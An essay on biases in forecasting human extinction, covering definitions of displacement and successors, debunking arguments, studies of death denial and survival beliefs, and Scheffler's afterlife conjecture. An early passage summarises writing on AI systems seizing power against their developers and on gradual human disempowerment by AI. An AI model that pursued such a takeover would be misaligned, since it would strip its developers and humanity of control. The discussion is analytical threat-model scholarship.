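# Motivated and cognitive biases in forecasting human extinction and replacement by successors

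## What it means for a forecast of extinction to be biased

A forecast of human extinction is an estimate of how likely humanity is to die out by a given date. Philosophers, AI researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public have made such estimates, mostly for this century, and they disagree widely. No track record can show whose estimate is right, because human extinction has never happened. Psychologists have found that wishes, fears and mental shortcuts distort people's judgments of more ordinary risks, and they might distort forecasts of extinction too. Someone might put the risk too low because the thought is unbearable, or too high because stories about the end of the world come easily to mind.

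Such a bias may exist without affecting forecasts of extinction, since a bias found in laboratory tasks may have no effect on this one. A forecast that is affected may still be correct, because two biases can cancel out and a person can reach a true belief for a bad reason.

### Extinction, displacement and successors

Human extinction is the death of every human, with no human descendants left. Displacement is humanity's loss of control over the future to other entities, whether or not humans survive. A successor is an entity that takes humanity's place, such as an AI system or an uploaded mind (a mind copied from a brain into a computer).

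Humans could go extinct without being replaced by successors. This would happen, for example, if an engineered virus killed everyone in 2060, at a time when no machine could keep itself running.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a self-described low-effort piece, argues that an AI takeover is more likely to displace humans without killing them all than to cause extinction. It covers the case where AI systems seize power against their developers' intentions. In that case, it puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for them to do it. Someone who accepted these figures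 and put the chance of takeover at 10% would answer 2.5% to a question about extinction from this cause and 10% to a question about displacement. If a survey mixed up the two questions, this forecaster's two answers would look like a disagreement between two people.

Replacement could also come gradually, with no seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe firms and governments handing over work and decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to competitors. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little reason to heed its citizens. In the milder version, people stay prosperous through shareholdings or a basic income but have less and less influence over the economy. In the harsher version, they can no longer afford necessities, and extinction becomes possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms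 behind this scenario and a similar one. Gradual replacement does not suit a yes-or-no forecast well because it has no obvious date.

Uploading causes the most trouble for definitions. If by 2090 everyone had willingly moved into a computer and the last human body had died, humans would be extinct and have successors by the definitions above. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, also concludes that humanity would be over, because humanity on that account needs human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosopher Toby Ord includes any new moral agents that humans bring about. Redwood Research does not count uploading as death if the person consents. So two people who expect the same events could put the probability of extinction near 100% and near zero.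 Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that people with different definitions can seem to agree about avoiding extinction while holding opposite views.

Writers also cite published figures for one outcome as estimates of another. Torres gives a range of roughly 16% to 30% for estimates of human extinction this century, citing Ord's book *The Precipice* among the sources. But Ord's one in six is the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable collapse that some people survive. None of this is bias, and most of it goes away once the question specifies which outcomes count.

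### Systematic error

*Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, describes Kelly's view of bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A basketball referee who favours one team is biased, while one who makes random mistakes that affect both teams alike is just bad at the job.

A forecaster who says 2% on Monday and 0.5% on Friday, with no news in between, shows random error. Averaging many such answers reduces random error but not a bias that every forecaster shares. Ignorance also differs from bias. Someone who knows nothing about pandemics or AI may be very wrong, but ignorance alone does not push their forecast up or down.

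A difference in values is not a bias in forecasting. Two people can both put the probability of extinction at 1% and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Torres separates the badness of going extinct (the deaths and suffering) from that of being extinct (the absence of everyone who would have lived later). Someone who counts only the first will rank priorities differently from someone who counts both, even if they agree on the probability.

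A review of Kelly's book objects that Kelly treats truth as one of the norms, so that people whose evidence misleads them count as biased. But people who once watched the sky and concluded that the sun circles the Earth were following their evidence. Humanity's long record of survival might mislead in the same way, and someone who carefully reasoned from it to a very low probability of extinction could be badly wrong without being biased. It is fairer to judge forecasters by what the available evidence supports. Wrong forecasts are then a symptom of bias, but a convincing one only when the errors recur in the same direction over many questions.

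### Cognitive and motivated bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error that comes from how the mind handles information, regardless of what the person wants. For example, most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park". They make this error even though they have no stake in the answer. The example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 catalogue of such errors, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. A motivated bias is a systematic error that comes from wanting a conclusion to be true or false.

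In the 1970s critics argued that people's existing beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated bias equally well. The psychologist Ziva Kunda replied in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by proposing a mechanism. She distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to get the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. A person with a directional goal searches memory for facts and rules that support the wanted answer and tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. The search feels fair because the person does not notice that a different wish would have turned up different facts. But people can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so a person who cannot build the case has to give up the conclusion.

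Experiments on personality show that motivation can shift people's beliefs about themselves, but only within limits. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some extraverts and introverts to think that extraversion was beneficial, and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did in every condition. In a related study, people led to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall introverted episodes from their own lives, which is what a biased memory search would produce.

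How far a wish can shift a belief therefore depends on how much the evidence constrains it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, reports that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is ambiguous, and that practical life limits it elsewhere. For example, there is little point in believing oneself a gifted athlete if every attempt to show it fails. The evidence about extinction this century is very ambiguous, and nothing in daily life would show that a forecast of 0.1% or 10% is wrong. Kunda's account thus allows motives to have a large effect on these forecasts, but it does not predict the direction, since one person may want humanity to be safe and another may want a career spent on preventing catastrophe to have been necessary. In the studies that Kunda reviews, a sincere wish to be right weakened several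 biases, but not those that come from judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Prior beliefs may still explain what looks like motivated bias. An engineer at an AI company who puts the risk at 0.1% may believe it because of the salary, or may have taken the job because of the belief. In an experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the influence of beliefs from that of preferences. They recorded whether participants thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study, with or without seeing its results. Beliefs and preferences each contributed to biased judgments, but a participant's belief might have come from the preference, or the preference from the belief.

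### Three signs of bias

The clearest sign of bias is error when judgments are checked against known outcomes. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky recounts, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. Respondents judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, but disease kills about 16 times as many. They systematically overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and a follow-up study found that the errors closely tracked which deaths two newspapers reported.

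Another sign of bias, which can be detected without a record of outcomes, is that the answer changes when an irrelevant feature of the question changes. Johnson and colleagues asked business students bound for Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Students asked about cover for the flight home offered $17.19 on average, those asked about both flights offered $13.90, and those asked about the complete trip offered $7.44. The students offered the least for the widest cover, so the description must have affected their answers. The response format, meaning the form in which a question asks for a probability, such as a percentage or "1 in X", should also make no difference.

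Finally, a person's answers can contradict one another. Tversky and Kahneman described a politically engaged philosophy graduate called Linda to 88 undergraduates, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The first can't be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The first of these tests cannot be applied to extinction, because it has not happened and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Researchers can score the same people on other questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), but they must then assume that accuracy on those questions carries over to extinction. Tests of wording and consistency can be run today, but they are weaker than they look. When someone says 1% under one wording and 5% under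 another, at least one answer is wrong, but the difference does not show which. Someone who puts every cause of extinction at a tenth of its proper probability can pass both tests. Hutmacher and colleagues find a similar problem in research on motivated reasoning generally, where it is often unclear what an unbiased answer would have been.

### Debunking arguments

Critics of a forecast often skip such tests and point to where the belief came from. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form, which for extinction might run:

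- **Causal premise:** people believe that humanity will survive the century because they find the alternative unbearable.
- **Epistemic premise:** finding something unbearable is an "off-track" process, one that does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** their belief that humanity will survive is unjustified.

Few people would dispute the epistemic premise. The causal premise is harder to establish, because Kahane requires the off-track cause to leave no room for any process that does track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, a fear of death might lead someone to study pandemics for ten years and arrive at a well-founded forecast. The causal premise can also hold in part when the belief is a probability. If fear lowers a forecast from 3% to 1%, evidence may still explain why the forecast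 was not 50%.

If the argument succeeds, it removes a justification for believing that humanity will survive, but it does not show that humanity will die out. It may apply equally to predictions of extinction, if some people make them because they make their own work seem important. Even if both beliefs are debunked in this way, people still have to examine the evidence about weapons, pathogens and AI.

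The argument has more force against an appeal to popularity. Ordinarily, if most people believe that the risk is small, that is some reason to think it is. But Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made a point about attitudes explained by evolution that applies here. If everyone would have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified.

A motive to agree with a claim makes agreement weaker evidence for it. Take the claim that the risk of extinction this century is below 1%, and suppose that people who follow the evidence accept it 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One such person's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Now suppose that half of all people would agree regardless, because they want to. A person then agrees 90% of the time if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 70% of the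 time if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), so agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. If everyone would agree regardless, the multiplier is 1 and agreement is not evidence either way. The multiplier never falls below 1, so the motive cannot turn agreement into evidence against the claim.

Kahane thinks that Parfit concedes too little to the debunker. If a belief rests only on intuition, debunking that intuition leaves the belief with no support. Many offhand answers to survey questions about extinction probably rest only on intuition.

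### A forecast of 1%

Suppose a person says that the chance of human extinction by 2100 is 1%. The following would be evidence of bias, and stronger evidence if the same slip kept recurring in the same direction:

- The person also says 2% for extinction by 2075. Extinction by 2075 is already part of extinction by 2100, so the later date cannot have the lower probability.
- Asked about separate causes, the person gives 0.6% to AI, 0.5% to engineered pandemics and 0.3% to nuclear war. If only one of them can be what finishes humanity off, the total must be at least 1.4%. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate events that can come about in any of several ways, and that extinction is such an event.
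- Over hundreds of other questions, events to which the person gives 1% happen 5% of the time. This shows a bias on those questions, and suggests one on extinction only if the questions are alike in the relevant way.
- Researchers give a random half of a large group a reason to want a low answer, and that half says 1% on average while the rest say 3%. This shows that a motive can move the forecast, though not that it moved this person's.

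These would not show it:

- A panel of experts says 10%. Either side may be biased, or they may have different evidence or different definitions.
- The person dreads death, or owns shares in an AI company. That establishes a motive and leaves open whether it changed the number.
- The person would not much mind if humanity died out. That is a value.
- Humanity is still here in 2100. Someone who said 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and someone who said 20% gave it 80%. Survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.24.

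## The difficulty of imagining one's own death

People who cannot take in their own death might also fail to take in the death of everyone, and so put the risk of extinction too low. This argument starts from an old idea about individual death, which combines four claims:

- People cannot imagine being dead from the inside.
- People do not believe that they will die.
- People avoid thinking about their own death.
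- People underestimate how likely they are to die by a given date.

Being unable to imagine death, avoiding the thought of it and misjudging its probability can each occur without the others. A 45-year-old may buy life insurance because they expect to die, even though they cannot imagine what being dead is like. They may avoid the subject for years and still guess their chance of dying before 65 about as well as the insurer does. Someone with severe health anxiety may think about death all day and overestimate their chance of dying this year.

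Only the last claim is about a probability. Researchers can test it by comparing people's beliefs about their chances of survival with life tables, which give the share of people who die at each age. The other claims describe possible causes of an underestimate.

### Freud's spectator

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, discussed the difficulty of imagining one's own death in *Reflections on War and Death*, a pair of essays from the spring of 1915 also translated as *Thoughts for the Times on War and Death*. Whenever people try to imagine their own death, he writes, "we survive ourselves as spectators". Someone who pictures their own funeral, for example, is still there to watch it. Freud infers that "at bottom no one believes in his own death".

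Freud knew that people say death is natural and inevitable. But he saw that they keep it out of conversation and, when someone dies, dwell on the accident or the infection, as if the death had been bad luck. He concluded that their disbelief in their own death must be unconscious. He reasoned that the unconscious cannot represent a negative, and that death is a purely negative idea.

Freud's claim that unconsciously no one believes in their own death is very hard to test, because he can account for both courage and fear. He suggests that much heroism comes from an unconscious conviction that nothing can happen to us, which could explain why a soldier runs towards enemy fire. He attributes the fear of death mostly to guilt, so a terrified soldier doesn't count against the claim either.

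### Bering's simulation constraint hypothesis

In Scientific American's *Never Say Die*, the psychologist Jesse Bering attributes the difficulty to the limits of experience rather than to an unconscious. According to the simulation constraint hypothesis, people imagine a situation by drawing on their own experience. Nobody has experienced a lack of consciousness, so people who try to imagine being dead substitute something they have experienced, such as sleep or darkness. This would be a cognitive bias rather than a motivated one. Bering presents the hypothesis as a rival to terror management theory, which holds that afterlife beliefs help people manage their fear of death.

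In a 2002 study, Bering told undergraduates about Richard, who died instantly when his car hit a utility pole, and asked them questions such as whether he was still thinking about his wife or could still taste the breath mint he had just eaten. Most of the students believed in some kind of afterlife, and most gave answers implying that Richard's mind carried on. But even among students who had ticked a statement that a person's consciousness ends permanently at death, 32% of answers about emotions and desires implied that these survived, as did 36% of answers about knowledge, such as remembering or believing. One of these students thought the questions were silly, but said that of course Richard knows he is dead, because there is no afterlife and he sees that now.

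Still, about two thirds of this group's answers were consistent with their stated belief. Richard is also a stranger, so the study did not measure how the students thought about their own deaths. *Cognitive Foundations of Afterlife Beliefs* (2010), a dissertation on this research, describes it as showing that people intuitively believe that others survive death. Bering gives a separate explanation for that belief in *The folk psychology of souls* (2006). He argues that people habitually assume that absent friends are somewhere, doing something, and cannot simply stop when a friend dies. This habit could explain some of the answers about Richard even if the students had no trouble imagining their own deaths.

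Bering and David Bjorklund also showed 200 children aged three to 12 a puppet show in which an alligator eats a baby mouse. Of the youngest children, 85% said the dead mouse's brain no longer worked, yet most also said he was hungry, or felt better, or was still angry with his brother. Older children gave fewer answers of this kind. Bering argues that if religion or the media taught children that the dead still think and feel, the belief should become more common with age. In a Spanish follow-up, five- and six-year-olds at a Catholic school and a secular school gave similar answers, and only older children's answers differed between the schools.

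The decline with age limits how much the constraint can explain. A 12-year-old has no more experience of being dead than a four-year-old. If older children still learn that a dead mouse is not angry, people can reach the right conclusion about death without being able to simulate it.

### Nichols on the word "I"

In *Imagination and immortality* (2007), the philosopher Shaun Nichols rejects Freud's explanation and attributes the obstacle to how imagination works. According to *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity* (Omoge, 2023), Nichols thinks imagination behaves peculiarly in thought experiments that use the word "I". Someone called Ana Ruiz can easily imagine that Ana Ruiz never existed by supposing that her parents never met. But she finds "I do not exist" harder to imagine because, as Nichols puts it, "I have to imagine that I perceive or know about my non-existence".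 Nichols concludes that this obstacle makes it easier to believe in immortality but does not force anyone to.

In *Minding mortality*, a review of brain-imaging research on death, Bengtson, Nordin and colleagues object that if belief in immortality followed naturally from the difficulty of imagining one's own death, nearly every religion should teach it. Many do not, and Judaism has historically put little emphasis on it. The objection works against the strong claim that people who cannot imagine their non-existence will believe they are immortal, but it has less force against Nichols's weaker claim.

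Dreamless sleep is a better reason to doubt the strong claim. People cannot imagine it from the inside either. Nobody ever experiences being unconscious, as the philosopher Thomas Clark points out in a passage that Bering quotes. Yet people do not doubt that they will be unconscious for part of the night, or under a general anaesthetic. They know about these states from clocks and from watching other people, and they have similar evidence that people die.

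### Imagining the world without oneself

A person can also imagine their own death from the outside, because picturing a scene from some point of view doesn't require imagining anyone there. Freud's spectator seems to rule this out only because whoever pictures the funeral must picture it from somewhere. A film can show an empty room even though someone had to hold the camera, and people can imagine the Earth before life without supposing that anyone was there to look. Philosophy Talk's *Am I in Everything I Imagine?* adds that imagining well often means leaving out parts of oneself. For example, someone who dreads rollercoasters has to set the dread aside to imagine enjoying one.

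Nichols argues in *Imagination and the I* that people respond differently to cases they imagine in the first person than to those they imagine in the third, and that some first-person intuitions are a poor guide to what the self is. The feeling that "I" could not cease to exist may be one of them. People need only the third-person view to write a will or to answer whether they will be alive in 2060.

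Someone may accept the outside view and still fail to apply it to themselves. Bengtson and colleagues quote Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, whose dying hero once learned a syllogism: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. Ivan Ilyich thinks it is correct about Caius but cannot accept that it applies to himself.

### Death words and one's own face

Dor-Ziderman, Lutz and Goldstein (2019), in *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat*, looked for a similar split between self and others in brain activity. They recorded 24 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and measured a response that resembles surprise. When someone sees the same picture several times and then a different one, the brain normally responds more strongly to the new picture. According to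 Live Science's *Your Brain 'Shields' Itself from the Existential Threat of Death*, this stronger response is a sign that the brain has learned a pattern and is making predictions from it. The measure does not require participants to report anything.

Each trial began with a word on the screen that was either related to death or merely negative. The researchers matched the two sets of words for unpleasantness, emotional intensity, length and frequency, so that a difference in responses could be attributed to death rather than to general unpleasantness. Below the word, either the participant's own face or a stranger's appeared three to six times, for a quarter of a second each time. A half-and-half blend of the two faces followed. To keep participants attentive, the researchers asked them to press a button whenever a face wore sunglasses.

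When the words were negative, the blended face produced the surprise response after about 250 to 300 milliseconds, whichever face came before it. When the words were about death, the researchers detected the response after the stranger's face but not after the participant's own. This difference was larger in people who answered questions about their fear of death more slowly, and the researchers took this slowness as a sign of fear. In a separate experiment, death words biased people's judgments of video clips that morphed between their own face and someone else's.

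The researchers concluded that they had found a plausible brain mechanism for death denial. Goldstein's interpretation, quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Our brains shield us from the full realization*, is that people shield themselves either by "shutting down predictions about the self" or by treating the information as about other people.

Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues later gave the task to 38 experienced meditators (*Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, 2025). The researchers had preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) the prediction that meditators would show less of this defensiveness. The meditators did produce a surprise response when death words appeared with their own faces. The researchers interpreted this as acceptance of death, which was associated with greater well-being and with more positive experiences of the sense of self dissolving during meditation.

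The Bial Foundation's *Can meditation change the way we face death?* (2025), a summary from the study's funder, reports evidence that meditation can shift the brain from denial to acceptance of death. But the researchers did not assign anyone to meditate, so people who were already at ease with death may have been more likely to start meditating or continue.

### From a missing response to "the brain denies death"

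In the crucial condition, participants see their own face several times and then a face that is half theirs and half a stranger's, and the usual surprise response to that change is missing. No trial tells participants that they will die, so the missing response doesn't show the brain rejecting that statement. The response may be missing because of denial, or because a death word beside one's own face draws attention away from a subtle change in the face. In a later study with the same task, participants spotted over 96% of the sunglasses in every condition, which makes general inattention unlikely, but sunglasses are much easier to notice than a blended face.

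In the later study, *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025) tested 50 people who had repeatedly taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. They expected these users to respond as the meditators had, but again found no significant response when death words were paired with the participant's own face.

The result is somewhat reassuring about the original study, which was small. In the ayahuasca users, the response to a change from one's own face under negative words averaged 0.46 standard deviations. If the true response were that large in every condition, a standard test on 24 people would miss it in any given condition about 40% of the time, so one missing response out of four is weak evidence. With 50 people, the researchers also found that the effect of death words differed significantly between one's own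 face and a stranger's, which is the comparison that matters. Even so, the response to one's own face with death words was not clearly zero, with a best estimate of 0.19 standard deviations and a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.47.

One result from ordinary people conflicts with the original finding. The team's grant report, *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*, describes 50 people with no experience of meditation in whom the defences against death had "collapsed". The team attributes this to the prolonged terror of Covid-19. That may be right, but the data could also mean that the original pattern does not hold reliably in the general population. When the researchers later compared ayahuasca users and meditators with ordinary people, they used the original 24 participants, not these 50.

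The labels "denial" and "acceptance" also need careful interpretation. The meditators were typically about 80% certain that consciousness continues after death, and the ayahuasca users about 90%. If the meditators' brain responses showed acceptance of death, they did not show acceptance that experience ends, which is what Freud thought nobody could believe.

The signal also does not track fear consistently. The ayahuasca users reported less fear of death than either the ordinary participants or the meditators, but their brain responses resembled those of the ordinary participants. The 2019 study had found a link between the signal and slow answers about fear, but among the ayahuasca users the correlation was close to zero (−0.09). People with a stronger denial signal reported less acceptance of death and more satisfaction with life, but neither result remained statistically significant after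 correction for the number of tests.

Other brain studies also leave it unclear whether the cause is motivated or cognitive. Bengtson and colleagues reviewed seven brain-scanning studies with 204 participants, whose average age was 22. In five of the six studies that compared conditions within the same people, words or sentences about death produced less activity in the insula than other unpleasant ones did. The insula is involved in the sense of self and in assessing threats. A motivated explanation is that people suppress thoughts about themselves to cope. The reviewers prefer the cognitive explanation that the insula helps people anticipate how a threat would feel, but cannot do so for non-existence because it would not feel like anything. They acknowledge that the choice of words may explain part of the difference, since the unpleasant words often described shameful acts, such as "corruption"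 and "slander", while the death words were more like "graveyard" and "corpse".

These findings are only indirect evidence about the probabilities people would state. Dor-Ziderman does not think that people consciously believe they will live for ever, and told ISRAEL21c, in *How our brains keep us from imagining our own deaths*, "We cannot rationally deny that we will die". The surprise response occurs within a third of a second, whereas someone who estimates their chance of dying before 75 has time to consider their age, their health and how long their parents lived. Any of these could outweigh an automatic reaction to a word and a face. The ayahuasca study measured fear, acceptance, well-being and belief in an afterlife, but not how long participants expected to live. Researchers could ask participants this and compare the answers with life tables. If the missing response reflects a bias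 in judging probability, the people with the strongest denial signal should most underestimate their risk of dying.

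## From one's own death to the end of humanity

The argument from personal death to extinction has three premises:

- People struggle to conceive of their own end.
- People think an event unlikely if they struggle to conceive of it.
- Humanity's end is like one's own.

If all three are true, people underestimate the probability of human extinction.

People do have trouble imagining being dead from the inside, though they can picture the world without themselves in it. The argument also depends on things seeming less likely when they are hard to imagine. Researchers can test this for death because death rates are known. If it holds, people of every age should overestimate their chances of survival, since nobody has experienced being dead.

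### Survival beliefs and life tables

In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2015) asked 400 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58 or 68 how likely they were to survive for periods of one to ten years, and compared the answers with official life tables. A 28-year-old man puts his risk of dying within five years at 7.2%, which is 12 times the actual 0.6%. A 68-year-old underestimates the risk of dying within ten years, putting it at 17.6% when it is 28.6%.

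Heimer and colleagues (2019) found the same switch from pessimism to optimism among about 4,500 people and in two standard American household surveys, and Jeong, Owadally and colleagues (2025) found it again in one of those surveys. The optimism of people in their late sixties is less certain than the pessimism of the young, because the 2015 panel had only about 80 people aged 68, and in a draft of *YOLO* with nearly 5,000 respondents, men of that age overestimated their chance of surviving ten years by only about five percentage points.

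Life tables give averages, so a respondent who knows they have a heart condition may look biased when they are just well informed. *Who can predict their own demise?* avoids this problem by comparing people's forecasts with whether they survived. On average, people underestimated their chances of survival by almost nine percentage points.

Simple denial of death cannot explain these errors, because people who did not really believe they could die would not overestimate their risk of dying by a factor of 12. Denial might begin only when death is near, which would fit the optimism of the old. But this explanation abandons the original argument, because being dead is no harder to imagine at 68 than at 28. The cause would have to be a growing wish to avoid the thought of death.

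Heimer and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people can picture different causes of death. Young people think of plane crashes and violence, while older people think of illness and ageing. Respondents in the 2015 survey said they gave unnatural causes about half as much weight as medical conditions or normal ageing, although unnatural causes account for only about 5% of American deaths. That all-ages figure is a somewhat unfair benchmark for young respondents, since accidents, suicide and homicide are the main causes of death for Americans in their late twenties.

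The larger survey has better evidence. Plane crashes and lightning kill roughly equal numbers of Americans, but a plane crash is easier to picture and gets more news coverage. Respondents who gave higher estimates of deaths in plane crashes were more pessimistic about their own survival, while estimates of the number of people struck by lightning were not linked to pessimism. This is only a correlation, and gloomy people may simply expect more planes to crash. But if ease of imagining explains the link, people's forecasts depend on how easily they can picture a way of dying, not on whether they can imagine being dead. Someone who can vividly picture an asteroid strike or a war with robots might then overestimate the risk of extinction, even if they cannot conceive of a world without minds.

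### Separating insensitivity from optimism

In the 2015 survey, 28-year-olds put their risk of dying within one year at 5.4%, when the true risk is 0.1%. Over five years the true risk is about six times as high, but their estimate was only a third higher, at 7.2%. Respondents seem to have had a rough sense that death was unlikely and to have given similar numbers whatever the period.

Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues (2021), in *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, separate this insensitivity to probability from optimism. They used a large American study of older people, which asks participants for the percent chance that they will reach a certain age, usually 11 to 15 years away. From the participants' health, habits and later deaths, they estimated each person's true chance of survival, p. They then related it to the stated chance with a probability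 weighting function:

stated chance = exp(−θ × (−ln p)^ξ)

If ξ and θ both equal 1, the stated chance equals the true one. Lowering ξ flattens the curve, so people give similar answers for likely and unlikely events. At ξ = 0, everyone with the same θ gives the same answer, whatever their true chance. Lowering θ raises every answer, which the researchers interpret as optimism.

A curve fitted to the answers alone could not show that these labels are right, so the researchers let ξ depend on scores in cognitive tests, such as recalling a list of words, and θ on agreement with statements such as "In uncertain times I usually expect the best". Both measures had the expected effects. For a person with average scores, the estimates imply a ξ of about 0.39 and a θ of about 0.84, which turn true chances of 90%, 50% and 10% into stated chances of about 71%, 48% and 31%.

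The researchers split the error in stated chances of survival into three parts, given here in approximate percentage points:

| Source of error | Age 65 | Age 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening found even in people with the best cognitive scores | −6 | +15 |
| Additional flattening linked to weaker cognitive scores | −5 | +5 |
| Optimism | +10 | +10 |

The survey asks 65-year-olds about reaching 80, which most of them will, and 85-year-olds about reaching 100, which few of them will. The flattening pulls both groups' answers towards the middle, so the younger group looks pessimistic and the older group looks optimistic.

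These results count against the idea that denial grows as death approaches, because the effect of optimism stays about the same from age 65 to 85. They also show how a motive could go unnoticed. At 65 the three errors almost cancel out, so comparing average answers with average survival would not reveal the optimism.

However, the ten points measure the difference between typical respondents and the least optimistic ones, who were more pessimistic than a neutral person would be. Compared with a neutral θ of 1, the average respondent's optimism adds only about five or six points. The questionnaire also measures a general expectation that things will turn out well, so optimistic people may expect a long life without having any special difficulty in facing death.

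If people treated humanity's survival as they treat their own, this curve would not support the argument about extinction. If the true risk of extinction this century were 1%, a person with average scores would put the chance of survival at about 87%, and so the risk at 13%, even with their optimism included. They would underestimate the risk only if the true figure were above about 53%. The researchers fitted the curve to people over 65 judging their own lives, so the exact figures mean little for extinction. But insensitivity to probability makes rare disasters look more likely than they are, and this effect can outweigh optimism.

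### Errors in beliefs and errors in percentages

Comerford argues in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (2021) that people may also have accurate beliefs but report them badly. Some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. In an American survey that Comerford describes, 63% of those who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75 said immediately afterwards that they did not think they were equally likely to live to 75 or die sooner. Others avoid the ends of the scale, so their answers are less extreme than their beliefs.

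Such habits can make people look more optimistic as they age. Suppose a 69-year-old woman gives herself a 50% chance of reaching 80. Two years later, the survey question is about reaching 85, and she says 50% again. She now looks much more optimistic, though she may not have changed her mind.

Comerford tested this with English data. Without correction, respondents' stated chances of survival rose relative to life tables by 1.2 percentage points with each year of age. When Comerford adjusted for the target age in the question, the rise disappeared (−0.17 points per year). Grouping respondents into arbitrary age bands instead did not remove it. Correcting for reporting habits also made the answers better at predicting who would die, which suggests that people knew more about their chances of survival than their stated percentages showed.

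The target age cannot explain everything, because Heimer and colleagues asked people of all ages about the same periods. The limits of the percentage scale may explain part of the rest. A 28-year-old whose true chance of survival is 99.9% has almost no room to err upwards, so careless answers lower the average. But Heimer and colleagues still found pessimism among the young and optimism among the old when they asked for an expected age at death, which avoids percentages. For example, 28-year-old women expected to live to 84, two years less than the life tables predict.

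Researchers still disagree about whether people tend to be pessimistic about their own survival when young and optimistic when old. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (2026), an actuarial paper, calls this pattern well established. Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026), in *Longevity Beliefs and Retirement Planning*, suspect that it comes from how survey questions are asked. They asked 1,000 working-age people in Northern Italy how long they expected to live and found no relationship between age and the error in their estimates. No respondent was over 60, so the survey could not have detected optimism in old age, but it should have detected any pessimism among the young.

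Changing the question can shrink the errors. In *Are Biases in Longevity Beliefs an Artifact?*, Crosetto, De Haan and colleagues (2025) had 3,105 Swiss respondents graph their beliefs about how long a typical person of their age and gender would live. Some drew the chance of still being alive at each later age, and others drew the chance of dying at each age. The two graphs contain the same information, but those who drew the chance of dying made much smaller errors. A fixed inability to believe in death would not explain this difference.

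### Other people die younger

Curi and colleagues found something that resembles denial, in that respondents did not apply what they believed about people like them to themselves. About 21% thought that people like them would die before 80, but only 1% expected to die that young themselves. The researchers also told a random half of the sample the official life expectancy for someone of their age, gender and county. Academic experts had predicted that these respondents would then expect to live about two years longer, but the information had virtually no effect.

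Although many respondents underestimated other people's lifespans, by eight years on average, they still expected to live to almost 85 themselves, close to the sample's average life expectancy of 84 years and nine months. *Longevity Pessimism, Misinformation, and Pension Choice* (Lot, 2023) likewise traces much of the pessimism of Swiss respondents to wrong information about how long people live in general. In the study by Crosetto and colleagues, asking people about themselves instead of a typical person made little difference, although they compared the two only in the format that produced larger errors.

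If people do make an exception for themselves, it could lower their forecasts of extinction, but only for dates within their expected lifetimes. A 30-year-old who forecasts extinction by 2060 is also forecasting their own early death, while extinction in 2250 would almost certainly not kill anyone alive today. Researchers could test for this effect by asking people of different ages about several dates. If it exists, younger people should give lower probabilities than older people for dates that the younger group expects to live to see, and the gap should disappear for extinction in later centuries.

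### Scheffler's afterlife conjecture

The claim that humanity's end is like one's own could still hold for an extinction that comes after one's death. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt it in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife", Scheffler means the lives of other people after one's own death.

Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth soon after they die. In a short piece for NYU Law, he suggests that a composer who knew this might see little point in composing, and a couple might decide not to have children. His afterlife conjecture is that people in this situation would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early.

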